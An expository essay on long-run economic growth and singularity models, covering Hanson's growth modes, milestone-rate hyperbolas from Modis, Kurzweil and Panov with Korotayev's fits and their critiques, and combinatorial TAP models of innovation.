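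Hanson replaced the oldest figures in De Long's series, which gave him 54 estimates from 2 million BCE to 2000. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to study output, instead of population, over so long a span.

### Adding exponentials together

The simplest version of the model is a sum of exponentials:

world product = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term is one mode, T is its doubling time and c sets its size. Total output grows at the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. Suppose an economy that doubles every 860 years contains a new sector that doubles every 15 years. When the new sector makes up 1 percent of output, the whole economy grows by only 0.13 percent a year. A century later, the new sector makes up about half of output and total growth is 2.3 percent. After another century, it makes up nearly all output and growth has settled at 4.7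 percent.

Hanson needed four terms for a good fit:

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Became the largest term | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BCE | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | over 6.3 |

Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the mode with the 58-year doubling time. The fit was much worse without it, but it seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum of exponentials allows.

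Roodman points out that, in this model, the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors but took time to become visible. That can't be literally true, because if the industrial term had always doubled every 15 years, its size in 1 CE would have been about 10⁻³⁸ of its size in 1903, far less than the output of a single person.

Hanson's own explanation is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may make more attempts to find one. Either way, size affects growth, as in Kremer's model, but only by bringing on the next transition.

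Before a new growth mode dominates, it should exist as something small that already grows at the new rate. Hanson suggests that scientific activity was this early form of modern growth. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He considers this weak evidence that modern growth depends on networks of specialists who share knowledge, whereas farming spread through the slower movement of seeds and tools.

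### Sharp and gradual transitions

To do without the unexplained fourth term, Hanson combined the modes with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a determines how abruptly y takes over from x. If a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. If a is very large, C nearly equals the larger mode, so growth switches almost at once when y overtakes x. As a approaches zero, the transition becomes infinitely slow. Hanson reads a value above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaces the old one, and a value below 1 as a sign that each makes the other more productive.

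The growth rate is again an average of the two modes' rates, but the weights are now proportional to x^a and y^a. When the new mode is a ninth as large as the old, its growth rate has a weight of 10 percent if a = 1. The weight is only 0.5 percent if a = 2.4, and 45 percent if a = 0.094. Hanson's fit produced the last two of these values:

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Overtook the previous mode | Doublings of output | a |
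|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

With these constants, the weight on farming rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, less than three of farming's own doubling times. The same change takes industry about 430 years, or 68 of its doubling times. Hanson finds this contrast plausible because farmers and hunters competed for land and labour. Better farming, however, freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools. But the fit implies that industry overtook farming only in 2020, when farming was a tiny part of the world economy. He concedes that much of the non-farming economy must then count as part of the farming mode.

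A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 12 percent a year, far above any rate the world has seen. In this version the industrial transition is only half complete, a point Hanson repeated in 2004 in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*.

These figures come from the May 2000 version. Hanson revised the paper again in October and December, and the December abstract describes the same pattern, with three modes that each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and raised output a few hundredfold. But he softened his May forecast that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The revised text quoted in *A note on historical economic growth* reads "could see", and in the December abstract he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

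### Is the comparison with the hyperbola fair?

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7 percent for the three-mode model, 1.8 percent for the sum of four exponentials and 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. These percentages may refer to the logarithms of output, which Hanson fitted, since they can hardly be ordinary percentage gaps between the curve and the data. World output didn't grow between 200 and 500 CE, but a 909-year doubling time implies a rise of 26 percent, so the curve must miss by about 12 percent at one end of that period or the other. The percentages are more useful for ranking the curves than for judging the accuracy of any one of them.

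The ranking also isn't quite fair, because both of Hanson's models have eight constants, while a hyperbola has at most three, for its pace, its scale effect and its critical date. The sum of exponentials has a level and a growth rate for each of four modes, and the CES version has the same for three modes plus two values of a. Errors in output carry over from one date to the next, as they do in population, and a commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* argues that eight constants can easily fit them. The commenter suggests generating random histories from a smoothly accelerating process and fitting Hanson's formula to those. If the formula fitted them about as well as it fits the real history, which the commenter expects, its good fit would not be evidence of separate modes.

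Predictions test a model better than fit does, because adding constants doesn't automatically improve predictions. Hanson refitted his models using only the data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and in his data it grew 37-fold. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the middle of the industrial transition at 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. He doesn't report the same test for the hyperbola.

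Hanson's constants can also be checked against growth since 2000. They imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 in the CES version and 2.4-fold in the sum. Roodman finds that it doubled. Hanson's data included De Long's allowance for new goods, and adding that at its average rate since 1800 would bring the actual figure to about 2.3. The sum closely matches this adjusted figure and the CES version matches it less closely, while the hyperbola had failed completely by 2004. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one reader notes that the recent slowdown is unexpected under Hanson's model too, although people often cite steady growth as evidence for separate modes.

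### Forecasting the next mode

Hanson assumes that two features of each transition are drawn at random from fixed distributions: how many times the growth rate doubles, and how many times output doubles before the next mode arrives. Past values then serve as samples of what the next transition might be like.

In the CES fit, the growth rate doubled 7.9 times between hunting and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. Hanson takes a third sample from before humans, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years. That rate would have to double 7.3 times to reach the growth rate of hunting. Halving the 6.3-year doubling time 7.9, 7.2 or 7.3 times gives 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

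The dates were less convincing. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode should have started in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had already passed when Hanson wrote the paper. Only the comparison with brain growth, which went through 16 doublings, gave a date in the future, 2072. Other ways of counting gave other dates:

| Method | Sample dates for the next mode | Next doubling time |
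|---|---|---|
| CES, doublings of total output | 1976, 1996, 2072 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| CES, doublings of each mode while it dominates | 2067, 2075, 2120 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Sum of four exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 | about 3 weeks to 4 years |

The exact doubling time thus depends on the choice of formula, even though the CES version's total squared error is only 8.5 percent smaller than the sum's. Hanson first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he expected a new mode within about 50 years and a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), from the same month, he used a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment, and put a switch to fast growth roughly 150 years away.

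To show what a transition might look like, Hanson worked through a case in which the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041. Between then and 2047, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

### What a forecast from two or three transitions is worth

Even if Hanson's assumptions are right, three samples are weak evidence about the fourth. If the speed-ups are independent draws from the same distribution, the next one has only about a one in two chance of falling within his range, between the lowest and highest of the previous three. If brain growth doesn't belong in the series, because it measures the size of an organ rather than an economy, two samples remain and the chance falls to one in three.

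Someone living before the Industrial Revolution would have had only one transition to extrapolate from. Farming had grown about 246 times faster than hunting, so they would have predicted a doubling time of 3.7 years for the next mode. The actual doubling time since 1950 has been 15 to 19 years. The method would have correctly predicted a drastic change, but with a growth rate four or five times too high.

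The forecast also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy has never reached. If the true value for industry is 15 years, the last speed-up was only about 60-fold, and another like it would give a doubling time of three months. Hanson mixes the two starting points in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He says that the economy doubles every 15 years or so and could speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and concludes that it would then double in a week to a month. Those factors would shorten a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. His range of a week to a month roughly matches a starting point of 6.3 years.

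It is also possible that no faster growth mode exists. The economy has twice moved to a faster mode, but that doesn't show it always will. An objection published on Econlib (2016) is that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence to support it. Hanson had already argued that the same kind of forecast would have sounded just as fantastic before farming or industry. This is a good reason not to dismiss the forecast for sounding absurd, but it doesn't make the forecast likely. *A note on historical economic growth* finds no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

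Because new transitions are so rare, Hanson has also looked for evidence in prehistory. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he says his model implies a smooth acceleration from around 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, without the separate revolution in human behaviour that many researchers had placed at about 50,000 years ago. He cites finds of stone-tipped spears much older than expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they also fit a continuous curve, and they don't fit his own estimates especially well. In the CES fit, growth stays within 10 percent of the hunting rate until about 9100 BCE.

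### Ever faster modes as superexponential growth

Roodman observes that a cascade of such revolutions would end in a singularity. If every mode lasts for nine doublings and grows 150 times faster than the last, a mode that doubles every two weeks lasts 18 weeks, the next 20 hours and the one after that eight minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into the day after those 18 weeks. Although growth is exponential within each mode, growth across the whole sequence is superexponential.

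Hanson's constants imply a value for the scale effect B, the number of times the growth rate doubles for each doubling of output. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times in the step to farming, so B is about 0.89. Output doubled 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate doubled 7.2 times in the step to industry, which gives 0.95. Averaged over whole modes, Hanson's steps follow nearly the same path as the simple hyperbola with B = 1. The two models differ mainly between transitions, when Hanson's allows centuries of steady growth and the hyperbola does not. Whether the historical record shows such steps or a smooth curve is disputed.

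Hanson thinks the economy would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition, so he doesn't expect an infinite series of growth modes. Even in a comparatively slow mode, with a doubling time of two years, the economy would double twenty times in forty years and become a million times larger. In the summary of his book *The Age of Em*, the next era lasts only a year or two.

### Brain emulation as the likely trigger

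In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that an innovation in one small sector can't start a new growth mode. Farming, mining, energy and construction each make up only a few percent of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which came to less than 10 percent of US output. Wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap replacement for human labour would affect nearly everything.

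Hanson thinks the most likely replacement is whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record every neuron and its connections, then run a computer model that responds to inputs as the original brain would. This requires good models of each type of brain cell, but not an understanding of how the mind works. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

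Hanson gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can make computers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of workers would fall at that rate too. And a larger computer industry would attract more research, which would make computers improve faster. Any machines that could do most mental work as well as people would have similar effects, even if they weren't emulations and were no smarter than people.

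These reasons support faster growth but don't establish how fast it would be. In 2000 Hanson wrote that formal models of machine labour gave doubling times of a year or so, or even much less. *Brain emulation economies* (2015) gives a doubling time of a month, a week or less, on the grounds that factories could produce both workers and equipment while natural resources remained plentiful.

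## Counting milestones: Modis, Kurzweil, Panov and Korotayev

Hanson worked from estimates of world output, which can't go back before humans existed. Other writers use only the dates of major events, such as the origin of life, the first cities and the invention of printing. If such events keep coming closer together, the gaps between them measure how fast history is accelerating. Physicists in Geneva and Moscow drew up two such lists in the early 2000s. The lists fit hyperbolas with critical dates of 2029 and 2027.

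### Turning dates into rates

The calculation needs only the dates of the events. On the Geneva list, the Industrial Revolution comes 225 years before 2000 and modern physics 100 years before. The gap is 125 years, so the rate of major events was 1/125, or 0.008 a year. Repeating this for each pair of neighbouring events gives a series of rates, to which a researcher can fit a curve.

Counting every event as one makes sense only if the events are about equally important. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap after it. Modis's complexity is therefore the rate of events in different units, not something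 he measured separately. He defended assuming equal importance by arguing that the events on a list of only the greatest ones will be of similar rank.

Modis collected 302 dates from 13 lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a museum display and a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him. He grouped them into 28 "canonical milestones" from the Big Bang to the Internet. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang and plotted the other 27 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Alexander Panov, the physicist in Moscow, compiled 20 turning points from the origin of life to 1991, mostly from Russian books. The last part of each list looks like this, with dates in years before 2000:

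| Modis and Kurzweil | Years | Panov | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | Neolithic revolution | about 10,500 |
| Wheel, writing, large civilisations | 4,907 | First states, writing | about 5,500 |
| Democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | Empires, Buddha, Socrates | about 2,650 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | Beginning of the Middle Ages | about 1,485 |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | Printing, first manufactures | about 500 |
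| Industrial Revolution | 225 | Steam and electricity | about 165 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | (none) | |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | Information revolution | 50 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | End of the communist bloc, global information | 9 |

### Two hyperbolas and their shrinking gaps

Andrey Korotayev, whose equations for population and technology resemble Kremer's, fitted a curve to each list. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Korotayev reports these results, where t is the year:

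Modis and Kurzweil: events per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Panov: events per year = 1.886/(2027 − t)

The fitted exponents on the time left were 1.003 and 1.01, and Korotayev rounded both to 1. Each curve accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates on a logarithmic scale. Korotayev was struck by the curves' resemblance to von Foerster's population formula, which has almost the same exponent and critical date. He attributed the close agreement of the dates largely to coincidence, but took the common shape as evidence of a regularity that has held for about four billion years.

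In the Modis–Kurzweil equation, the gap between events is one divided by the rate, so each gap takes up 1/2.054, or 49 percent, of the time left before 2029. That leaves 51 percent, so each gap is 51 percent as long as the one before. After an event in 1829, the next five would come in 1926, 1976, 2002, 2015 and 2022, at gaps of 97, 50, 26, 13 and 7 years.

By the same reasoning, each gap in Panov's list should be 47 percent as long as the last. Panov calculated that gaps shrink by a factor of 2.67, which makes each one 37 percent as long. Most of the disagreement comes from rounding the exponent, because a difference of 0.01 changes the rate by a quarter at four billion years before the critical date. If the exponent is exactly 1, Panov's dates give a constant of about 1.6 instead of 1.886, and each gap should be 38 percent as long as the last. These percentages are averages, and individual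 gaps vary widely. One is a seventh as long as the gap before it, and another is 10 percent longer than the gap before it.

Panov's own extrapolation put the critical date at 2004, so the same list has yielded two dates 23 years apart.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, explain the curve by combinations of earlier elements. They point out that the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically, while their total number approaches infinity only logarithmically. If each gap is half as long as the last, only about 25 milestones would occur between one year and one second before the critical date.

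Still, the equations predict frequent milestones in the years just before it. In 2026 the Modis–Kurzweil curve requires an event as important as the Industrial Revolution about every 18 months, and Panov's requires nearly two a year. It is hard to tell whether such events are happening, because the method has no rule for what counts as a milestone. Someone who counted recent advances in artificial intelligence as several separate milestones could make events fit the curve for a while.

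### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue. He argues in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) that evolution, biological or technological, uses the methods of each stage to produce the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. In a 2005 talk, *Kurzweil's Law*, he said this rate doubles about every ten years.

Korotayev objects that Kurzweil's own milestones don't follow an exponential curve. If their rate had always doubled every ten years, it would have been about 10³⁰ times lower in 1005 than in 2005. On the fitted hyperbola, it was only about 43 times lower. A hyperbolic rate doubles each time the time left before the singularity halves, which would have taken 12 years from 2005 but 512 years from 1005. Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time therefore fits the curve fairly well around the time he spoke, but not over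 the longer record.

Kurzweil gives the equations behind his law in an appendix to his book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power that a given sum of money buys. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V = c₁c₂W

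Knowledge then grows exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. But Kurzweil's data showed computing power doubling every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by its end. To account for this, he adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). The increase in knowledge now depends on both:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

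The growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself grows by a constant percentage. The solution is

W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential. For any date t, e^(c₄t) is finite, so W is finite too and there is no critical date.

In Kurzweil's fit to twentieth-century computing data, the computing power that $1,000 buys has a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 11 months in 2023 and eight months in 2049. By his estimate, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain in about 2023 and of all human brains together in about 2049. The curve is smooth in both years, and also in 2029 and 2045, the dates for which he is best known. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything a person can by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it. He calls the second event the Singularity, although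 the curve has no mathematical singularity in that year.

Kurzweil knew that his equations would have a singularity if knowledge, W, grew at a rate proportional to W^a, with a above 1. He rejected this possibility because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched the trends so far.

Sandberg questions the assumption that resources grow on a fixed schedule. Better technology presumably enlarges the economy that pays for computers, so N should depend on W. If N were proportional to W^0.1, say, knowledge would grow in proportion to W^1.1. This is the general equation with a scale effect B of 0.1, and it has a singularity. Sandberg's claim that any positive feedback of this kind would produce a singularity is slightly too strong, because growth is still double-exponential if its rate rises only with the logarithm of knowledge,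 as in the first of Moravec's two rules. Kurzweil uses this weaker feedback in a second derivation, arguing that a network becomes only logarithmically more useful to each user as it grows. Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* places the threshold for a singularity somewhere between computing power proportional to W and computing power proportional to W², sooner than he had expected. Kurzweil's law thus avoids an infinity because of a choice about feedback that the evidence doesn't settle.

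### Modis's bell curve

Modis reached the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. He plotted the rate against each milestone's number in the list instead of its date. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor produce an exponential curve on such a graph, but a hyperbola when the rate is plotted against time. In his exponential fit, each gap was a little less than half as long as the one before. The gaps after the Internet would have been 13, 6, 3 and 1.4 years, and all later gaps together would have added about another year.

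Modis preferred a logistic curve, in which total complexity follows an S-shape and its growth rate follows a bell curve. In this fit, the growth rate peaked around 1990. The next gaps between milestones would be 38, 45, 69 and 124 years, and the tenth would be more than ten thousand years. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, he inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life.

*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* observes that the data can be read as either half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity. Modis chose the logistic curve, partly because he found endless acceleration absurd and partly because a statistical test gave it a confidence level of 70 percent, against 30 percent for the exponential. But these percentages measure how well each curve agrees with the data, and 30 percent is not low enough to reject the exponential.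 The two curves also differ noticeably only at the last few milestones. Modis had only one source for each twentieth-century milestone, and he says he assigned these milestones an average margin of error "arbitrarily."

Modis expects a slowdown partly because an overconnected system can lose its ability to adapt. He also argues that societies tend to bring runaway trends under control, as they did with road deaths and the spread of AIDS.

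The forecasts have had a mixed record. Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, about twenty years later, notes that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which appeared. The logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033, and Modis (2022) expected another around 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone, and his list in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) dates it to 2023. This is 28 years after the Internet, whereas the logistic curve had predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential curve a gap of 13.

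The 2026 paper fits a new bell curve to 14 milestones, from the control of fire to AI. In this fit, the rate peaks at about the present and the next milestone comes around 2050. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The most recent gap is the shortest in the list, so the decline Modis describes is still a forecast. The fit explains 98 percent of the variation, but he calculated this on an ordinary scale, where a few recent milestones with very high rates account for nearly all the variation.

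### An inflection instead of an explosion

Korotayev accepts the hyperbola as a description of the past but does not expect the rate of change to explode. He points to population, which followed a hyperbola for centuries and stopped following it in the early 1970s, about half a century before von Foerster's critical date. He thinks the milestones are behaving the same way, and that the critical date marks an inflection from acceleration to a slowdown that has already begun. Panov, after arriving at 2004, began studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth. The Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan, who uses their curves, disagrees and takes them as a sign of an exceptionally deep transition around the middle of this century.

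Korotayev strengthens the comparison with population by using a result from Alexey Fomin, who found that in human history population rose by a roughly constant factor, about 2.5 to 2.8, between one of Panov's turning points and the next. If each milestone goes with the same proportional rise in population, then

milestones per year = population growth rate / ln α

where α is that factor. With α at 2.67, the denominator is almost exactly 1. When population grew by 2.2 percent a year in the 1960s, milestones should have come about every 45 years. At the growth rate of 0.9 percent in 2023, they should come about every 109 years. That would be a marked slowdown.

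But the link between inventions and population may not have survived the end of the Malthusian regime. It also cannot explain why the same hyperbola extends through the billions of years before humans existed. Bellina and colleagues go further and call it a mistake to treat the two hyperbolas as products of one process, because one describes the size of the population and the other only the rate at which milestones occur. Korotayev had made the same distinction in 2018 and used Fomin's result to connect the two.

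### Would any list of memorable events fit?

The curve has a simpler explanation. People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, and someone compiling a list of milestones to cover all of history will tend to space them evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a list contains three events from 100 to 1,000 years ago, three from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and so on. The rate is 3 in 900 years for the more recent period and 3 in 9,000 years for the earlier one, so going back ten times as far makes the rate ten times lower.

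In general, if a list has k events for every tenfold increase in age, and τ is the number of years before the present, then

events per year = k / (2.3 × τ)

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The rate is inversely proportional to the time before the present, so the list follows a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1. History itself does not enter the calculation. Important events could have occurred at a steady pace for four billion years, and the list would look the same if the compiler kept an ever smaller share of the older ones.

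If each event on the list is half as old as the one before, such as 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, the gap after each event is half its age τ. The rate is then 2/τ, so the constant is 2. Korotayev's constant for the Modis–Kurzweil list is 2.054.

Such a list would put the critical date at the time of writing, not in 2027 or 2029. But only the most recent part of the record determines the date, as with the log-log plot of world output. With the constant at 2.054, the gap after the Industrial Revolution gives a critical date of 2032, the gap after modern physics gives 2003, and the gap after DNA and the transistor gives 2042.

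The near-perfect fit is also less impressive than it seems. The gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age, so over ten billion years the gaps and ages shrink together almost automatically. If someone scattered 27 dates at random on a logarithmic scale over that span, a hyperbola would typically account for about 97 percent of the variation. The actual figure of 99.9 percent means the milestones are more evenly spaced on that scale than random dates would be.

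Modis's method helps to explain this evenness. He sorted his 302 dates into time intervals that widen logarithmically into the past, choosing the intervals so that each would contain one cluster. He noticed a similar problem with Sagan, one of his sources, who seemed at times to be filling the slots of his calendar one by one. Modis also assigned many of the exact dates himself, including all of Boyer's. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, so Modis added a thirteenth of his own, partly to fill that gap. The events that matter most for the critical date therefore depend heavily on one person's judgement.

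Korotayev had doubts about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events, but he was persuaded because they had arrived at almost the same equation without sharing any sources. Only one event has essentially the same name and date on both lists, and the lists differ greatly between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. These differences are good evidence that neither list influenced the other, but weaker evidence against the memory effect, because two compilers who space events evenly on a logarithmic scale will get the same exponent however different their events are. The table also shows that the lists follow much the same sequence for the last twelve thousand years, the period that determines the critical date. Sandberg reports that Modis later criticised Kurzweil over the independence of the data.

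Estimates of population and output also show the acceleration, so it isn't just a product of the memory effect. But because of that effect, the milestone lists add little evidence about the acceleration's mathematical form or critical date. One test would be to compare lists compiled in different periods. If memory produces the curve, later lists should give later critical dates. Korotayev cites a 1909 calculation by the American historian Henry Adams, who worked from human history alone. Adams got 1921 by one method, only 12 years after he wrote, and 2025 by another.

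## Combinatorial models: inventions made from earlier inventions

Combinatorial models offer a reason, missing from the milestone lists, why major events should come ever faster. Most inventions combine existing things, as the first aeroplane combined a glider with an internal combustion engine, and each new invention can become part of later ones. The number of possible combinations therefore grows faster than the number of inventions. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and there are 1,023 ways to choose one or more of them. With twenty inventions, there are more than a million ways.

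The "adjacent possible" is the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for the new things that people can make in one step from what already exists. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) gives the example of the Space Shuttle, which became part of the adjacent possible only once rocketry was within reach.

### The equation term by term

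Kauffman and his colleagues express the idea in the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)·M(t) + α₁·C(M,1) + α₂·C(M,2) + α₃·C(M,3) + …

M is the number of different things that exist at step t. The extinction rate μ is the share of them that disappears each step, as carriages did after cars arrived. C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, so C(M,2) is the number of pairs. α_i is the share of those combinations that succeeds in one step, and it usually falls as i rises because larger combinations are harder to make work. C(M,1) represents changes to a single thing, such as a better axe, and some versions leave it out.

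In the simplest version nothing disappears and every combination has the same chance of success, α. The sum is then α·(2^M − 1), because each thing is either in a combination or not, and the empty combination doesn't count. With α = 0.001 and ten things at the start, about one of the 1,023 combinations succeeds in the first step. The following steps go like this:

| Step | Number of things |
|---|---|
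| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 21.9 |
| 4 | about 3,900 |
| 5 | a number with about 1,180 digits |

In *The TAP equation* (2022), Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues found this pattern of a long plateau followed by a sudden explosion in most versions of the equation. Each additional thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the next thing takes at most half as long to appear. Lower chances of success lengthen the plateau but don't prevent the explosion. If there are two things at the start and only combinations of two or more count, the total passes ten billion after 85 steps when α is 0.01, and after 7,800 steps when α is 0.0001.

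Extinction makes little difference either. In the case with α = 0.01, the total explodes if μ is below 0.005, and everything eventually disappears if μ is higher. Even at μ = 0.0049, the explosion comes after 327 steps. Only an extremely precise balance would keep the total steady for long.

Cortês and colleagues also studied a version in which people often modify single things but rarely combine them. The total grows by a steady 1 percent per step until about step 210, when there are about 17 things, and then explodes. Because the exponential phase gives almost no warning, they conclude that nobody could predict the date of the explosion. If they are right, the model makes a sudden takeoff conceivable but undermines attempts to predict its date from historical growth. The model would also be hard to refute, since centuries of steady growth would be compatible with a later explosion.

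### The Industrial Revolution as an inevitable takeoff

In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) apply the equation to the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have always tinkered with what they had, and that this tinkering was certain to produce a long period of slow change followed by a takeoff. On this view, the takeoff needs no special cause such as English institutions or Calvinism.

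Their version allows combinations of up to four goods. The relative chances of success for one, two, three and four goods are 1/36, 1/144, 1/324 and 1/576, all multiplied by a constant P of about 0.0006. When M is large, the four-good term dominates and growth is proportional to M⁴. This corresponds to a scale effect B of 3, so the continuous version still has a finite-time singularity. To get from goods to output, they use

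Y = M·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

where K is capital and L is population. With suitable constants, simulated output roughly follows world output from 1 to 2015 CE.

The fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. Koppl and colleagues take population from historical estimates instead of deriving it, and population growth accounts for most of the growth in output before 1800. The number of goods, M, also has to rise surprisingly little. If capital keeps pace with output, income per person in their formula grows roughly as M^1.5, so a fourteenfold rise in income requires only about six times as many goods, or about 290 if there were 50 at the start. Steel and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that the variety of tools rose from perhaps thousands to billions over the last 5,000 years. So M in this fit is more like an index of technology than a count of goods.

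The time scale is also puzzling. With the published constants and 50 goods at the start, the model explodes after about 60 steps, so each step would have to last more than thirty years for the run to cover two millennia. Yet 6 percent of capital wears out per step, which is a typical figure for one year.

Even if the mechanism is right, it explains why a takeoff would eventually come, but not why it came around 1800. Halving P doubles the wait, so anything that made tinkering more successful, including institutions, would have made the takeoff come earlier. Koppl and colleagues acknowledge that rulers who seize inventors' gains lower P, but stress that the takeoff still comes eventually. They decline to forecast a technological singularity and cite von Foerster's date as a warning.

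### Milestones, population and output

Bellina and colleagues try to derive several of the known hyperbolas from the TAP equation by choosing which terms to keep. For milestones they keep all of them and set α_i = α^i, so each extra ingredient lowers the chance of success by the same factor. The sum is then (1 + α)^M − 1, which is close to e^(βM) with β = ln(1 + α). In continuous time this gives

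dM/dt = ν·e^(βM)

where ν sets the pace. If ρ stands for dM/dt, the number of milestones per year, it follows that

dρ/dt = β·ρ²

This is the general equation with B = 1, applied to the rate of milestones instead of their total.

For population they keep only the pairs, because they treat reproduction as an interaction between two people. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs among N people, or about N²/2, so

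dN/dt = γ·N²

This is the same equation with N in place of ρ, which is why the two curves look alike. The equations alone don't justify Bellina and colleagues' inference that different processes lie behind the curves. If every milestone multiplied population by the same factor, e^β, then N would be proportional to e^(βM), and the milestone equation would turn into the population equation. Korotayev's argument from Fomin's result makes this link. The fitted values of β are evidence against it, since they imply a factor of 1.7 or 1.8 per milestone, while Fomin found 2.5 to 2.8.

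For output, K, the model pairs each unit of output with each person, so growth is proportional to K·N. Historically, output has grown roughly as the square of population, so the model replaces N with √K and gets dK/dt = δ·K^(3/2), or B = 0.5. That exponent comes partly from the historical data, not only from counting combinations.

| Series | Terms kept | What follows the hyperbola | Fitted critical date |
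|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil milestones | All | Rate | 2058, ± 18 years |
| Panov's milestones | All | Rate | 2016, ± 3 years |
| World population | Pairs of people | Total | 2084, ± 0.6 years |
| World output | Output paired with people | Total | 2048, ± 0.4 years |

The narrow margins for population and output are misleading because both curves fit poorly. The population curve implies that the population grew by about 120 million people a year around 2020, but it actually grew by about 75 million. For 1700, the curve gives 1.3 billion people, more than twice the figure in Kremer's series or HYDE.

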